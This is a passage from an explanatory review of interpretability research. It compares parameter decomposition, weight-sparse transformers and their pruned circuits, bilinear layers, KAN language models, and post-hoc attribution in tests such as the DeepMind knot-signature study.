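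*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) trains such parts to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues strengthened the method by requiring the output for every input to survive the removal, whole or partial, of any combination of the unneeded parts. They use an optimiser to search for the most damaging combination. Removing all the unneeded parts together would be too weak a test, because if one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing even though each affects the result.

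The method divided 24 weight matrices of a language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active parts. On average, the model needed 205 of these parts for each word or word fragment. Many parts had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to opening brackets. Giving the method up to eight times as much capacity left the number of active parts almost unchanged, while the number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to capacity. This is good evidence that the method avoids feature splitting. However, the parts were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, and some did two unrelated jobs.

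With the weaker test, 14 parts seemed enough to explain how the model closes an angle bracket, but this circuit failed completely when the optimiser partly restored the supposedly unneeded parts. A circuit selected with the strict test had 158 parts. The weaker test also suggested that one group of attention parts had no effect on the prediction, because the probability of a closing bracket stayed near 1 without them. Removing the same parts from the actual model cut that probability from 0.547 to 0.015. Other methods that prune a network to a small circuit, including those for weight-sparse models, carry the same risk if they test only one way of removing the rest.

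Even the stricter decomposition fails under a long adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues had an optimiser attack only parts that the method had marked as unneeded, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. They do not know how much robustness a faithful explanation needs, because a long enough search can exploit tiny effects that would never matter in practice. They also have not worked out how the parts interact in the nonlinear steps between matrices.

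If we know what a part of a model does, we should be able to change the model predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a part that responds to the start of text emoticons such as ":)". They rewrote its output pattern by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", for a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, while fine-tuning on ten examples damaged unrelated text more than the manual edit did. The researchers chose this task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted only to emoticons, so the result doesn't show how often such edits would succeed.

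## Can the weights of a language model be made readable?

Bushnaq and colleagues had to split a trained language model's weights into about 10,000 parts before they could describe any of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make that step unnecessary by training language models with so few connections that a person can trace some of them by hand. In an ordinary, or dense, model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and a concept may be spread over many neurons. If each neuron can have only a few connections, spreading a concept uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere, so training should favour keeping each concept in one place.

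### Training with few connections

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token (a word or fragment of text). Each position in this list is a residual channel. Attention and MLP layers alternate, each reading from the channels and adding to them. In a dense model, every neuron in an MLP layer reads every channel.

Gao and colleagues start with a dense model. After each training step, they keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the share they keep over the first half of training. If a matrix contains 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 and they keep two weights, those are 0.9 and −0.7. The next step still calculates an update for all four positions, so a weight that was set to zero can return if its update makes its absolute value larger than that of a kept weight. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

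The models learned from Python code, and most had eight layers and 2,048 channels. One part, a table of how often each token follows each other token, stayed dense. The table feeds directly into the prediction, which means the sparse weights don't need to store these frequencies, and its meaning is obvious.

Making a model sparser worsened its predictions but made its circuits smaller. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and also made its circuits smaller.

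### Finding the circuits

To compare models, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one task, the model must close a string with either a single or a double quote. In another, it must follow a variable with either `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable is a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A node in a circuit is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. They gave every node a switch that, when off, fixes the node at its average value over the training data (mean ablation). They used an optimiser to search for the fewest nodes that keep the loss on the task at 0.15, which is roughly an 86% probability for the right token. The size of the circuit is the number of edges, or nonzero weights,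 between the remaining nodes.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed, so the model needs those nodes.

However, counting edges favours sparse models. Ten neurons connected to ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model, but only about ten if one weight in ten survives. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) shows how this can mislead, using image transformers that had most of their weights removed after training. Circuits contained about 3 times fewer weights after 70% were removed and about 9 times fewer after 90%, roughly what the deletions alone would produce. They made up no smaller a share of the surviving weights. A model trained to be sparse may organise itself differently, and fewer edges do make a circuit easier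 to trace, but the 16-fold figure cannot separate the effect of any such reorganisation from that of having fewer weights.

### Closing a string

The clearest circuit decides how to close a string such as `("hello`. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

First, two neurons in the earliest MLP layer respond to the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes in general. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so its sign shows which kind it is.

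Then an attention head copies the quote type to the end of the text. The head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and takes a weighted average of the earlier tokens' values. Here the quote detector supplies the key and the quote type supplies the value. Suppose the key is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at four other tokens, and the query is 1. Each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of query times key, so the opening quote gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 4) ≈ 403/407, or 99% of the weight. The head's output is almost exactly the quote type, which raises the probability of the matching closing quote.

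The query barely depends on the text. When the researchers replaced the query with a constant throughout the training data, the average loss rose by 0.000026. Some nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data, but others also responded to unrelated things.

The circuit's four main components (two neurons, a query-key channel and a value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that somebody could have found the circuit by following the weights, without examples of the task. They did not try this, and instead located it by pruning the network on the task.

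### A reading that predicted a failure

In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One value channel detects opening brackets. An attention head gives every token about the same weight, so it averages this signal over the whole text and writes the result to a single residual channel. If the average is high enough, a second head raises the probability of two closing brackets.

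Anyone who understands this circuit can see a flaw in it. The average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |

The first two lists need different endings but give the same average, and the long nested list looks even less nested than the short flat one. The researchers predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. They also got the model to close a flat list with two brackets by placing a comment with unmatched opening brackets before the list. Dense models of similar ability failed on long lists too.

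The long-list failure is better evidence than the size of the circuit because it appeared in the complete model, not just the pruned one, and on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit. People hope readable parameters will reveal problems like this one, which tests on short lists would have missed.

The bracket circuit was much harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The description omits another 59 channels and neurons, which have 1,217 edges. The researchers also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task.

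The researchers only partly explained a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place and copy the type forward. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day to explain. The team had chosen these circuits because they looked simple.

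### The cost of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as dense models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that scattered nonzero weights make poor use of the chip units that multiply dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in those units, but only about 60 trillion elsewhere. Better software would help, but the researchers do not expect weight-sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones or to reach the level of the best language models.

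They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge. Even in the existing models, the circuits cover only a small part of the computation. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that large parts remain uninterpreted.

A related design limits the activity of neurons instead of the connections between them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLP layers let only the most active neurons pass on a signal. Most of its neurons respond to one recognisable thing, and it has compact circuits. Making the layers moderately wider offset the accuracy lost to extreme sparsity.

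### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models take so much compute that OpenAI wants to use them to explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt by training a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with "bridges" between them. Before each attention or MLP layer, one part of a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another part translates in the opposite direction. Training rewards accurate translations, as well as hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, that match the dense model's predictions.

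The researchers then used the sparse model to decide how to alter the dense one. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quote and calculated how the sparse model's quote-type channel would have differed for a single quote. They translated this difference through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. The effect was weaker when they made a similar change to a channel that distinguishes `while True`, which needs a colon, from `return True`, which does not.

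These tests show that the dense model stores the quote type in a form the bridge can detect, and that later layers use it. They do not show that the dense model computes the quote type by the same steps, because a bridge can match the results of two computations even when their steps differ.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate each weight matrix W of a dense model by a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

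W ≈ AB.

Like parameter decomposition, this method splits W into simple parts, but each part involves only a few channels. A part that reads 5 channels and writes to 5 has 10 connections, although it stands for 25 entries of W. The method chooses A and B so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of real activations.

When Yan and colleagues compared their method with transcoders on single matrices at equal accuracy, their method needed less than 1% as much data, and its circuits usually had fewer connections. It also worked on a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, which is far larger than any of the weight-sparse models. In the small model GPT-2, it could replace all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once after some further training. However, a reader studies AB rather than W, so any error in the approximation becomes an error in the explanation.

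### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

All of these circuits depend on pruning, and pruning can create a mechanism that the full model does not use. A 2026 Anthropic Fellows Program replication of the OpenAI work found several such mechanisms. The models were trained on simple English stories and tested on three tasks: matching a pronoun to a name, choosing the right pronoun when a sentence names two people, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

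The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, even when the author counted nodes instead of edges. On the question-mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

The author then pruned a model on a nonsense task, in which "is" should follow a male name and "when" should follow a female name. A model trained on stories has no reason to contain a circuit for this, but pruning still found one, with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, and this difference was too small to show which task was nonsense. Switching off a node changes what all later nodes receive, so searching for the best nodes to switch off is a form of training and can produce new behaviour.

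Pruning also changed the roles of nodes. In one circuit, a node was negative for female names after pruning but positive for male names in the full model. In another, an attention head in the full model attended mainly to the name in the sentence. Pruning removed the parts that direct attention, so the head attended to every token equally. It still gave the right answer because the only signals left for it to copy came from names. Someone reading the pruned circuit would wrongly conclude that the model does not need to locate the name.

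The most damaging result concerns new inputs. In the two-person task, the pronoun has to match the first person named. The prompts used for pruning always named one man and one woman, so two rules fit them equally well:

| First person, second person | Correct pronoun | Rule 1: match the first person | Rule 2: take the opposite of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rita, Leo | her | her | her |
| Leo, Rita | him | him | him |
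| Leo, Peter | him | him | her |

When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it cannot have been relying on rule 2. The author repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were small and accurate on the original prompts but gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so they did not show how the full model works.

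Part of the cause is a rescaling step just before a transformer's output. A pruned model has smaller activations, so this step magnifies them more, and a weak signal that hardly affected the full model's output can determine the pruned model's answer. Keeping the original scaling during pruning led to much larger circuits. It improved results on same-gender prompts in a larger model but made them worse in a smaller one.

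The author concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training is. Another reason not to apply the result directly to OpenAI's circuits is that the author set deleted nodes to zero, rather than to their averages, to get smaller circuits. The author later thought that averages might have been more faithful, but even the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes.

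OpenAI's method is open to the same kind of error. For each model and task, Gao and colleagues ran 256 rounds of pruning with different settings, which gave the search many chances to find a convenient circuit. They also say that their circuits are not fully faithful under a stricter test, in which an unneeded node can take any value it has on real text. In early trials, this test was much harder to pass than mean ablation. Their reading of the bracket circuit is more secure because it correctly predicted what the full model would do, a kind of test that the pruned pronoun circuits failed.

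### Describing one weight at a time

Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim study individual weights without pruning in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a single weight in an MLP layer to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then uses the most affected places to generate up to 100 rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short Python function, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

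A rule for when a weight matters is scored by removing the weight, restoring it only where the rule applies, and measuring how much of the increase in loss this reverses. The test is then repeated with the weight restored only where the rule does not apply. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only at numbers reverses 0.0009 of this increase and restoring it only elsewhere reverses 0.0001, the rule "the token is a number" accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. A weight counts as interpretable if restoring it where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of its effect and restoring it elsewhere recovers at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that always applied would recover the full effect without explaining when the weight matters.

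A rule could still fit one sample of text by chance, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the rules on new text. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The two story models come from the replication and have the same architecture. Pythia-70m is an ordinary pretrained language model.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Consistently, over ten samples of new text |
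|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The headline figure is that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description of what they are for. The detailed results range from about 10% to 35%, depending on the model and the strictness of the test. Sparse models score higher than dense models on every measure, and the relative gap is wider on stricter tests. This is partly because a dense model divides its work among many more weights, so few of them have a large effect on their own. In the sparse models, weights with large effects were the easiest to describe, and about a quarter of them passed the strictest test.

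The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the four models always ranked in the same order. The form of the rules also matters. One weight in a string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. No rule about the current token alone could describe this weight, because a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the rules could also use up to eight previous tokens, the weight passed easily. Other weights may have failed only because their role depends on grammar or meaning, which these rules cannot express.

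Descriptions of single weights can add detail to the description of a neuron. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and the best rules for its nine nonzero input weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim emphasise that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. They also suggest that most parameters of a sparse model have an explanation if one counts the zeros, which do nothing. That is true, but it would be equally true of an untrained network with 99% of its weights at zero. Most of the nonzero weights, which perform the model's computation, have no such explanation yet.

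### Layers that multiply

Another way to make weights readable is to remove functions such as ReLU, which make a weight's effect depend on whether its neuron is active. Each unit of a bilinear layer instead multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use the fact that every output of such a layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. In symbols, it is xᵀQx, where x is the list of inputs and the matrix Q comes from the weights alone. Linear algebra can then rewrite the output as a sum of squares:

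xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

The patterns v₁, v₂ and so on are eigenvectors of Q. They are at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalue λ of each measures how strongly it contributes.

Consider a unit that computes (a + 3b)(3a + b). Its weights are 1, 3, 3 and 1, which tell a reader little. Multiplying out gives 3a² + 10ab + 3b², and the decomposition gives

4(a + b)² − (a − b)².

The unit therefore responds mainly to the sum of a and b, whether that sum is positive or negative, and a difference between them reduces its output. This rewriting is exact, needs no data, and is unique if all the λ differ. It does not always give the easiest form to recognise. For example, it turns a unit that computes ab into the same difference of squares that made multiplication hard to see in a plain KAN.

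On images of handwritten digits, the strongest patterns looked like strokes or whole digits, and a handful per digit were enough to classify almost as accurately as the full layer. The strongest patterns were similar between training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (identical patterns would score 1). In models trained without safeguards against overfitting, some patterns picked out stray pixels at the edges of the images. Pearce and colleagues used these patterns, without running the model, to design a mask that makes it misclassify digits.

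They also tried a public challenge to recover a secret picture from a network that labels images by their similarity to it. Earlier solvers had needed the original data and a hint. When they trained a bilinear network on the same task, the strongest pattern in its weights revealed the picture. They could not use the method on the original network because it had ordinary layers.

The weights of language models are harder to read. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that handles negation. When the text is heading towards a word like "bad" and the current word is "not", the circuit favours words like "good" instead. Neither condition has much effect alone, and the two strongest patterns reproduce the circuit's output fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers say they picked this circuit as a clear example. Although the decomposition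 needs no data, they also had to know which outputs to examine. For digits, these are the ten classes, but inside a deep language model they came from sparse autoencoders, which learn from text, so choosing what to decompose still required data.

Attention is another obstacle. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes how to represent an entire transformer, including attention, as a single table of numbers. But this table changes with every input, so nobody can read it from the weights alone.

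Bilinear layers take much less compute to train than sparse weights. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers predict text as well as the layers in current language models when trained for the same time, and slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that bilinear layers perform worse in some settings, and proposes a modified layer that closes the gap while keeping the readable structure.

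### A language model with 884,736 curves

In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) replaced the MLP layers of a small transformer with KAN layers. They trained the model, which has six layers and about 10 million parameters, on short conversations with a fictional fish. Each KAN layer connects 384 inputs to 384 outputs, which makes 147,456 edge functions per layer and 884,736 in all.

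Software can plot and measure every one of these curves. Alves and Vicente scored each by how far it departs from the best-fitting straight line, relative to the curve's overall size. They found that 87.8% were clearly nonlinear and only 0.4% were inactive. The results were almost the same for a model trained on a standard collection of text for small language models. Alves and Vicente also traced how single inputs affect single outputs in an ordinary MLP, and those curves were about as nonlinear. However, a KAN computes with its curves, so someone can delete or edit one, while the MLP curves are only a way of probing the network.

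Many of the KAN's curves looked simple. Among the 50 most active in each layer, 93% closely matched one of six standard functions, usually a cubic. But the splines were so coarse that each curve could only be a mixture of six fixed shapes. With finer splines, the share that matched a standard function fell:

| Grid intervals per spline | Close match to a standard function | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
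| 2 | 97% | 0.288 |
| 5 | 18.7% | 0.312 |
| 10 | 13.3% | 0.371 |

Only about 63% of the curves in an untrained network with coarse splines matched, so training contributed something. But the simplicity came largely from the choice of spline, and a reader could easily mistake it for a discovery about language.

The curves also helped with pruning. Removing the least active 20 to 25% hardly affected the model's predictions, whereas removing curves at random did much more harm. But being able to see each curve gave little practical advantage here, because an MLP could be pruned nearly as well. Removing 30% of the curves raised the KAN's loss by 0.008, and removing 30% of an MLP's neurons, chosen by their activity, raised its loss by 0.011.

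The KAN didn't predict language better, either. On a test of whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, the spline KAN scored about 59% and an MLP scored about 63%. KANs with other kinds of curve matched the MLP but ran more slowly. Alves and Vicente recommend KANs as experimental tools for studying language models, not as replacements for MLPs.

Looking at each of the 884,736 curves for ten seconds would take more than 300 eight-hour days. A reader therefore needs software to rank or summarise them, and that ranking or summary is an analysis of the model, even if each curve is readable by itself.

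The curves' inputs also have no names, a problem that more time would not solve. In a KAN trained on exp(sin(πx) + y²), a parabola in the first layer means that the output depends on y², where y is a quantity the user measured. In the language model, a parabola means that one hidden channel depends on the square of another. Alves and Vicente measured the shapes of the curves but did not identify what the channels stand for, so the model is not decomposable in Lipton's sense.

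The string-closing circuit is easier to understand, although its weights are numbers rather than curves. Its neurons respond to things a programmer can name, and only nine connections matter for the question. Someone had to run the model on examples to discover both facts.

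## How do readable parameters fare against post-hoc methods in direct tests?

Researchers seldom test a readable model and a post-hoc method on the same problem. The best-known exception comes from pure mathematics. A team led by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, applied feature attribution to an MLP and found a new theorem about knots. The inventors of KANs later studied the same problem using a network with readable parameters.

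### Two routes to the same knot formula

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. An invariant is a quantity that stays the same however you bend the loop without cutting it. Some invariants come from algebra, including a whole number called the signature, and others measure the geometry of the space around the knot. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) suspected that the geometric invariants could predict the signature, a link nobody had established.

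Davies and colleagues trained an MLP with three hidden layers of 300 units. It gave the right signature for 78% of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25%, and was never wrong by more than 2. They then measured how much a tiny change in each input affected the network's error on average. The error was most sensitive to the real and imaginary parts of one geometric invariant, μ = μᵣ + iμᵢ, and to a second invariant, λ. A new MLP with only these three inputs was as accurate as the first.

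The attribution method could go no further. The mathematicians on the team thought about the three quantities and combined them into a new one, which they called the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²).

The signature is roughly half the slope. For example, if λ = 20 and μ = 1 + 2i, the slope is 20/5 = 4 and the predicted signature is 2. A linear model with the slope as its only input also scored 78%, so the slope contained everything the MLP had extracted. The team first conjectured a limit on how much the signature could differ from half the slope, but some specially constructed knots violated it. They then proved a revised version with an extra geometric term.

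Davis (2021) argues in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* that the network played a small part in this project. It contributed to two of the eleven steps, and its only result was that three numbers predict the signature fairly well. Davis argues that conventional statistics would probably have produced the same result, since there were about a dozen inputs and millions of examples.

Liu and colleagues used a KAN for the problem, with 17 inputs, one hidden node and an output for each of the 14 possible signatures. This network has 31 curves with six coefficients each, or nearly 200 parameters.

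| Model | Inputs | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's MLP | All | About 200,000 | 78% |
| KAN | 17 | About 200 | 81.6% |
| KAN | μᵣ, μᵢ and λ | About 100 | 78.2% |
| Linear model | Slope | A few per signature value | 78% |

Liu and colleagues say the MLP has 300,000 parameters, but three hidden layers of 300 units come to about 190,000. With either count, the thousandfold difference is not due to the KAN's architecture, because a group at Georgia Tech found soon after the KAN paper appeared that an MLP with 60 parameters reaches 80% accuracy. That result also supports Davis's view that the problem was easy. The KAN's small lead in accuracy means little, because the two papers' scores differ even for the same quantity. The slope scored 78% in DeepMind's test and 83.1% in Liu and colleagues' test.

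The KAN did make the important inputs easy to find. When Liu and colleagues drew the network with each curve shaded by the size of its output, the same three inputs stood out. This shading is itself a simple form of feature attribution.

The KAN ranked μᵣ as the most important input, while DeepMind's attribution, according to Liu and colleagues, ranked μᵢ first. To check, they predicted the signature from one input at a time and got 65.0% accuracy with μᵣ and 43.8% with μᵢ. The formula for the slope suggests how both rankings could be right. Since λ is positive, the slope has the same sign as μᵣ, so μᵣ alone separates positive signatures from negative ones. But where μᵣ and μᵢ are equal, a tiny change in μᵢ alters the slope much more than a tiny change in μᵣ does. Gradients measure this sensitivity to small changes, which is different from how much an input reveals by itself.

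Getting a formula out of the KAN took more help. The automatic procedure returned three expressions with accuracies of 62.6%, 71.9% and 84.0%, and the most accurate was a long nest of exponentials, sines and tangents. When the researchers assumed that the answer was a ratio of two polynomials, they obtained

4.76λμᵣ/(3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²),

which scored 82.8% and looks much like the slope. They already knew that the slope was a ratio of this kind. Another of their formulas left out μᵢ and still scored 77.8%, so accuracy alone would not have led them to the right one.

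Liu and colleagues also tried a version of the task that did not single out the signature. They trained 200 KANs to tell real knots from fake ones, which they made by shuffling each invariant's values among the knots. The networks fell into three groups, each relying on a different relation between invariants. All three relations were already known, and the researchers write that they "have not discovered anything new yet".

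This comparison is a weak basis for ranking the two approaches. DeepMind's team faced an open question, while Liu and colleagues knew which inputs and formula to expect. Both methods produced the same shortlist of inputs, and both needed people to supply the form of the equation.

DeepMind's team had a second result, with no KAN counterpart, on a 40-year-old conjecture that a certain kind of graph determines a certain polynomial. The graphs can have more than 360,000 nodes, so mathematicians find it hard to develop intuition about them. Davies and colleagues trained a graph network to predict the polynomial and used attribution to find the parts of each graph that mattered most. One type of edge appeared unusually often in those parts, although the network had no information about edge types. The mathematicians used this clue to find a new way of dividing up the graph and a formula for the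 polynomial. Davis accepts that simpler statistics could not have replaced the network here. Reading a KAN's curves would not be straightforward either, because a graph is not a short list of named quantities, each with its own curve.

### One tool for both kinds of network

*KAN 2.0* contains a cleaner comparison, because the same program analyses a KAN and an MLP. This program, the tree converter, works out how a function groups its inputs. It ignores the weights and curves, and examines only how the output responds to the inputs. It relies on facts such as these:

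- If f is a function of x₁ and x₂ plus a function of x₃ and x₄, the effect of a small change in x₁ does not depend on x₃. In symbols, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₃ = 0.
- If f is a product of two such functions, the same holds for the logarithm of |f|.
- If x₁ and x₂ affect f only through one combined quantity, the ratio of ∂f/∂x₁ to ∂f/∂x₂ does not depend on the other inputs.

For f = (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 4x₁(x₁² + x₂²) and 4x₂(x₁² + x₂²). Their ratio is x₁/x₂ regardless of x₃ and x₄, so the program puts x₁ and x₂ in one group. It then repeats the tests on larger and larger groups to build a tree that shows which inputs combine first.

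The researchers tried the tree converter on networks trained on this function and on sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²). With enough training, the converter produced the correct tree for both the KAN and the MLP. On the second function, both networks at first behaved like a product of three separate functions, one per input, but moved to the correct structure as their errors fell.

*KAN 2.0* warns that the result can depend on the random seed and on the threshold for treating a derivative as zero. Second derivatives are also fragile because training fits only the outputs. Adding 0.01 sin(100x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but changes its second derivative by up to 100.

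These two examples suggest that a scientist can recover the structure of a function without a special architecture. Any network that fits smoothly and accurately has roughly the right derivatives, and the tree follows from them. Architecture matters more for someone who wants to see the structure in the network's own connections. *KAN 2.0* tested this by rearranging neurons to shorten the strongest connections, which leaves the function unchanged. In one task, nine yes-or-no inputs were split into three groups of three, and the output was the majority of the three groups' majority votes. The grouping was visible in the KAN even before the rearrangement. The MLP's first layer showed some sign of it, but the overall structure stayed unclear. On an easier task with five independent outputs, the rearrangement revealed the separate parts of both networks, and the KAN's parts were simpler.

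### Benchmarks with a known answer

In 2021, William La Cava and colleagues introduced SRBench, a shared benchmark for symbolic regression, in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*. They ran 14 symbolic regression methods and seven other machine learning methods on 252 problems, 130 of which have a known formula. SRBench measures how well a method fits the data separately from whether it finds the formula. A formula counts as exact only if it matches the true one up to an added or multiplied constant. Suppose the true formula is y = 3a − 2b, where a and b are independent and have equal variance. The answer 3.1a − 2b explains 99.92% of the variance in y, which passes the benchmark's 99.9% accuracy threshold, but it does not count as exact.

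One entrant, AI Feynman, relies on post-hoc analysis. It trains an ordinary neural network on the data, tests the network for symmetries and separable parts much as the tree converter does, and uses any it finds to split the search for a formula into smaller searches. It recovered exact physics formulas from noiseless data more often than the other entrants, but its developers had designed it for this kind of problem. With noisy data it lost this lead, and several methods performed about equally well. An opaque network can therefore be a useful step towards a readable formula, at least when the data are clean.

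A later benchmark, LLM-SRBench (2025), tests language models that propose equations. Its 239 problems include familiar laws in unfamiliar forms, so that a model cannot rely on memorized formulas. When the benchmark was released, the best system recovered 31.5% of the formulas, but that result predates the current generation of models.

These benchmarks treat the formula itself as the explanation and do not test whether anyone understands it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also judges interpretability by the formula's form, saying that symbolic regression aims at simulatability because a person can inspect a short expression directly.

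Other benchmarks score feature attributions. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) provides artificial datasets whose distributions are known exactly, so researchers can calculate the correct Shapley values and compare a method's estimates with them. The correct answer has to describe the trained model, not just the rule that generated the data. If the rule uses x₁ but the network has learned to use an identical input x₂, a benchmark with x₁ as its answer would penalize an attribution method for correctly identifying x₂.

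### Pixel scores against heat maps

Lobet and Chiaromonte compared intrinsic and post-hoc explanations of images. Their pointwise-interpretable networks score every pixel, multiply each score by the pixel's value, and add up the results to make the prediction. The sum is simple, but the scores come from a deep network whose parameters are no more readable than usual. The post-hoc method was Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find the regions that raise an ordinary image network's score for a class and shows them as a heat map.

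The pictures contained squares, circles and triangles, and the networks had to tell whether a triangle was present. A correct explanation should mark only the triangles. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained 30 networks of each kind from different random starts and generally required at least 98% accuracy on validation pictures. They scored each explanation by multiplying the share of triangle pixels it marked by the share of other pixels it left unmarked. For example, marking 90% of the triangle pixels and leaving 80% of the rest unmarked gives 0.72, while a uniform map at half strength gives 0.25.

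When the researchers used the raw maps, the pointwise networks scored considerably higher than Grad-CAM, except for the accurate variant whose explanations were hardly better than chance. When they turned each map into a yes-or-no mask, using the threshold that gave the best score, only pointwise networks with additional training techniques matched or beat Grad-CAM. One technique averaged ten networks, and another penalised a network if its explanation changed when it was given only the pixels it had marked. The best scores came from networks trained with the correct masks for 25 training pictures, which is possible only if someone already knows the answer.

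The researchers chose the thresholds using the correct masks for the test pictures, which a real user would not have. This favours Grad-CAM. Far fewer thresholds gave it a score above 0.9, so a real user would be more likely to miss them.

They also checked whether a network could still classify a picture from only the pixels its explanation had marked. The pointwise networks lost less accuracy than the ordinary networks with Grad-CAM, especially with the averaging or the penalty. This test gives better evidence of faithfulness than the overlap with the triangles, because a network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a faithful explanation would then mark only that corner.

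The pointwise networks took about twice as long to train. The test covers only one post-hoc method and one set of simple drawings. In a second experiment, on satellite images of floods, a pointwise network was trained only on the total area of water in each image but still marked 80% of the flooded pixels, compared with 90% for a network trained on detailed flood maps. That experiment did not include a post-hoc method.

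### Starting from an algorithm

*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* makes a network's parameters meaningful by setting their starting values to carry out a known algorithm, the scattering transform. This algorithm filters an image with small wave patterns of different sizes and directions, takes absolute values, filters again and averages. Training then adjusts the weights to classify textures such as fabric or stone, and a penalty can limit how far they move from their starting values.

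To check whether the trained filters were still wave patterns, the researchers found the standard pattern closest to each one. Filters from the algorithmic start stayed much closer to such patterns than filters from a random start, even when both had moved equally far. With the strongest penalty, their directions, frequencies and widths hardly changed. The table shows accuracy on three datasets with all the training data.

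| Dataset | Original algorithm | Trained, strong penalty | Trained, no penalty | Random start, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describable textures | 35.4% | 40.8% | 43.3% | 34.1% |
| Satellite images | 87.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% |
| Materials | 40.6% | 50.0% | 57.2% | 55.4% |

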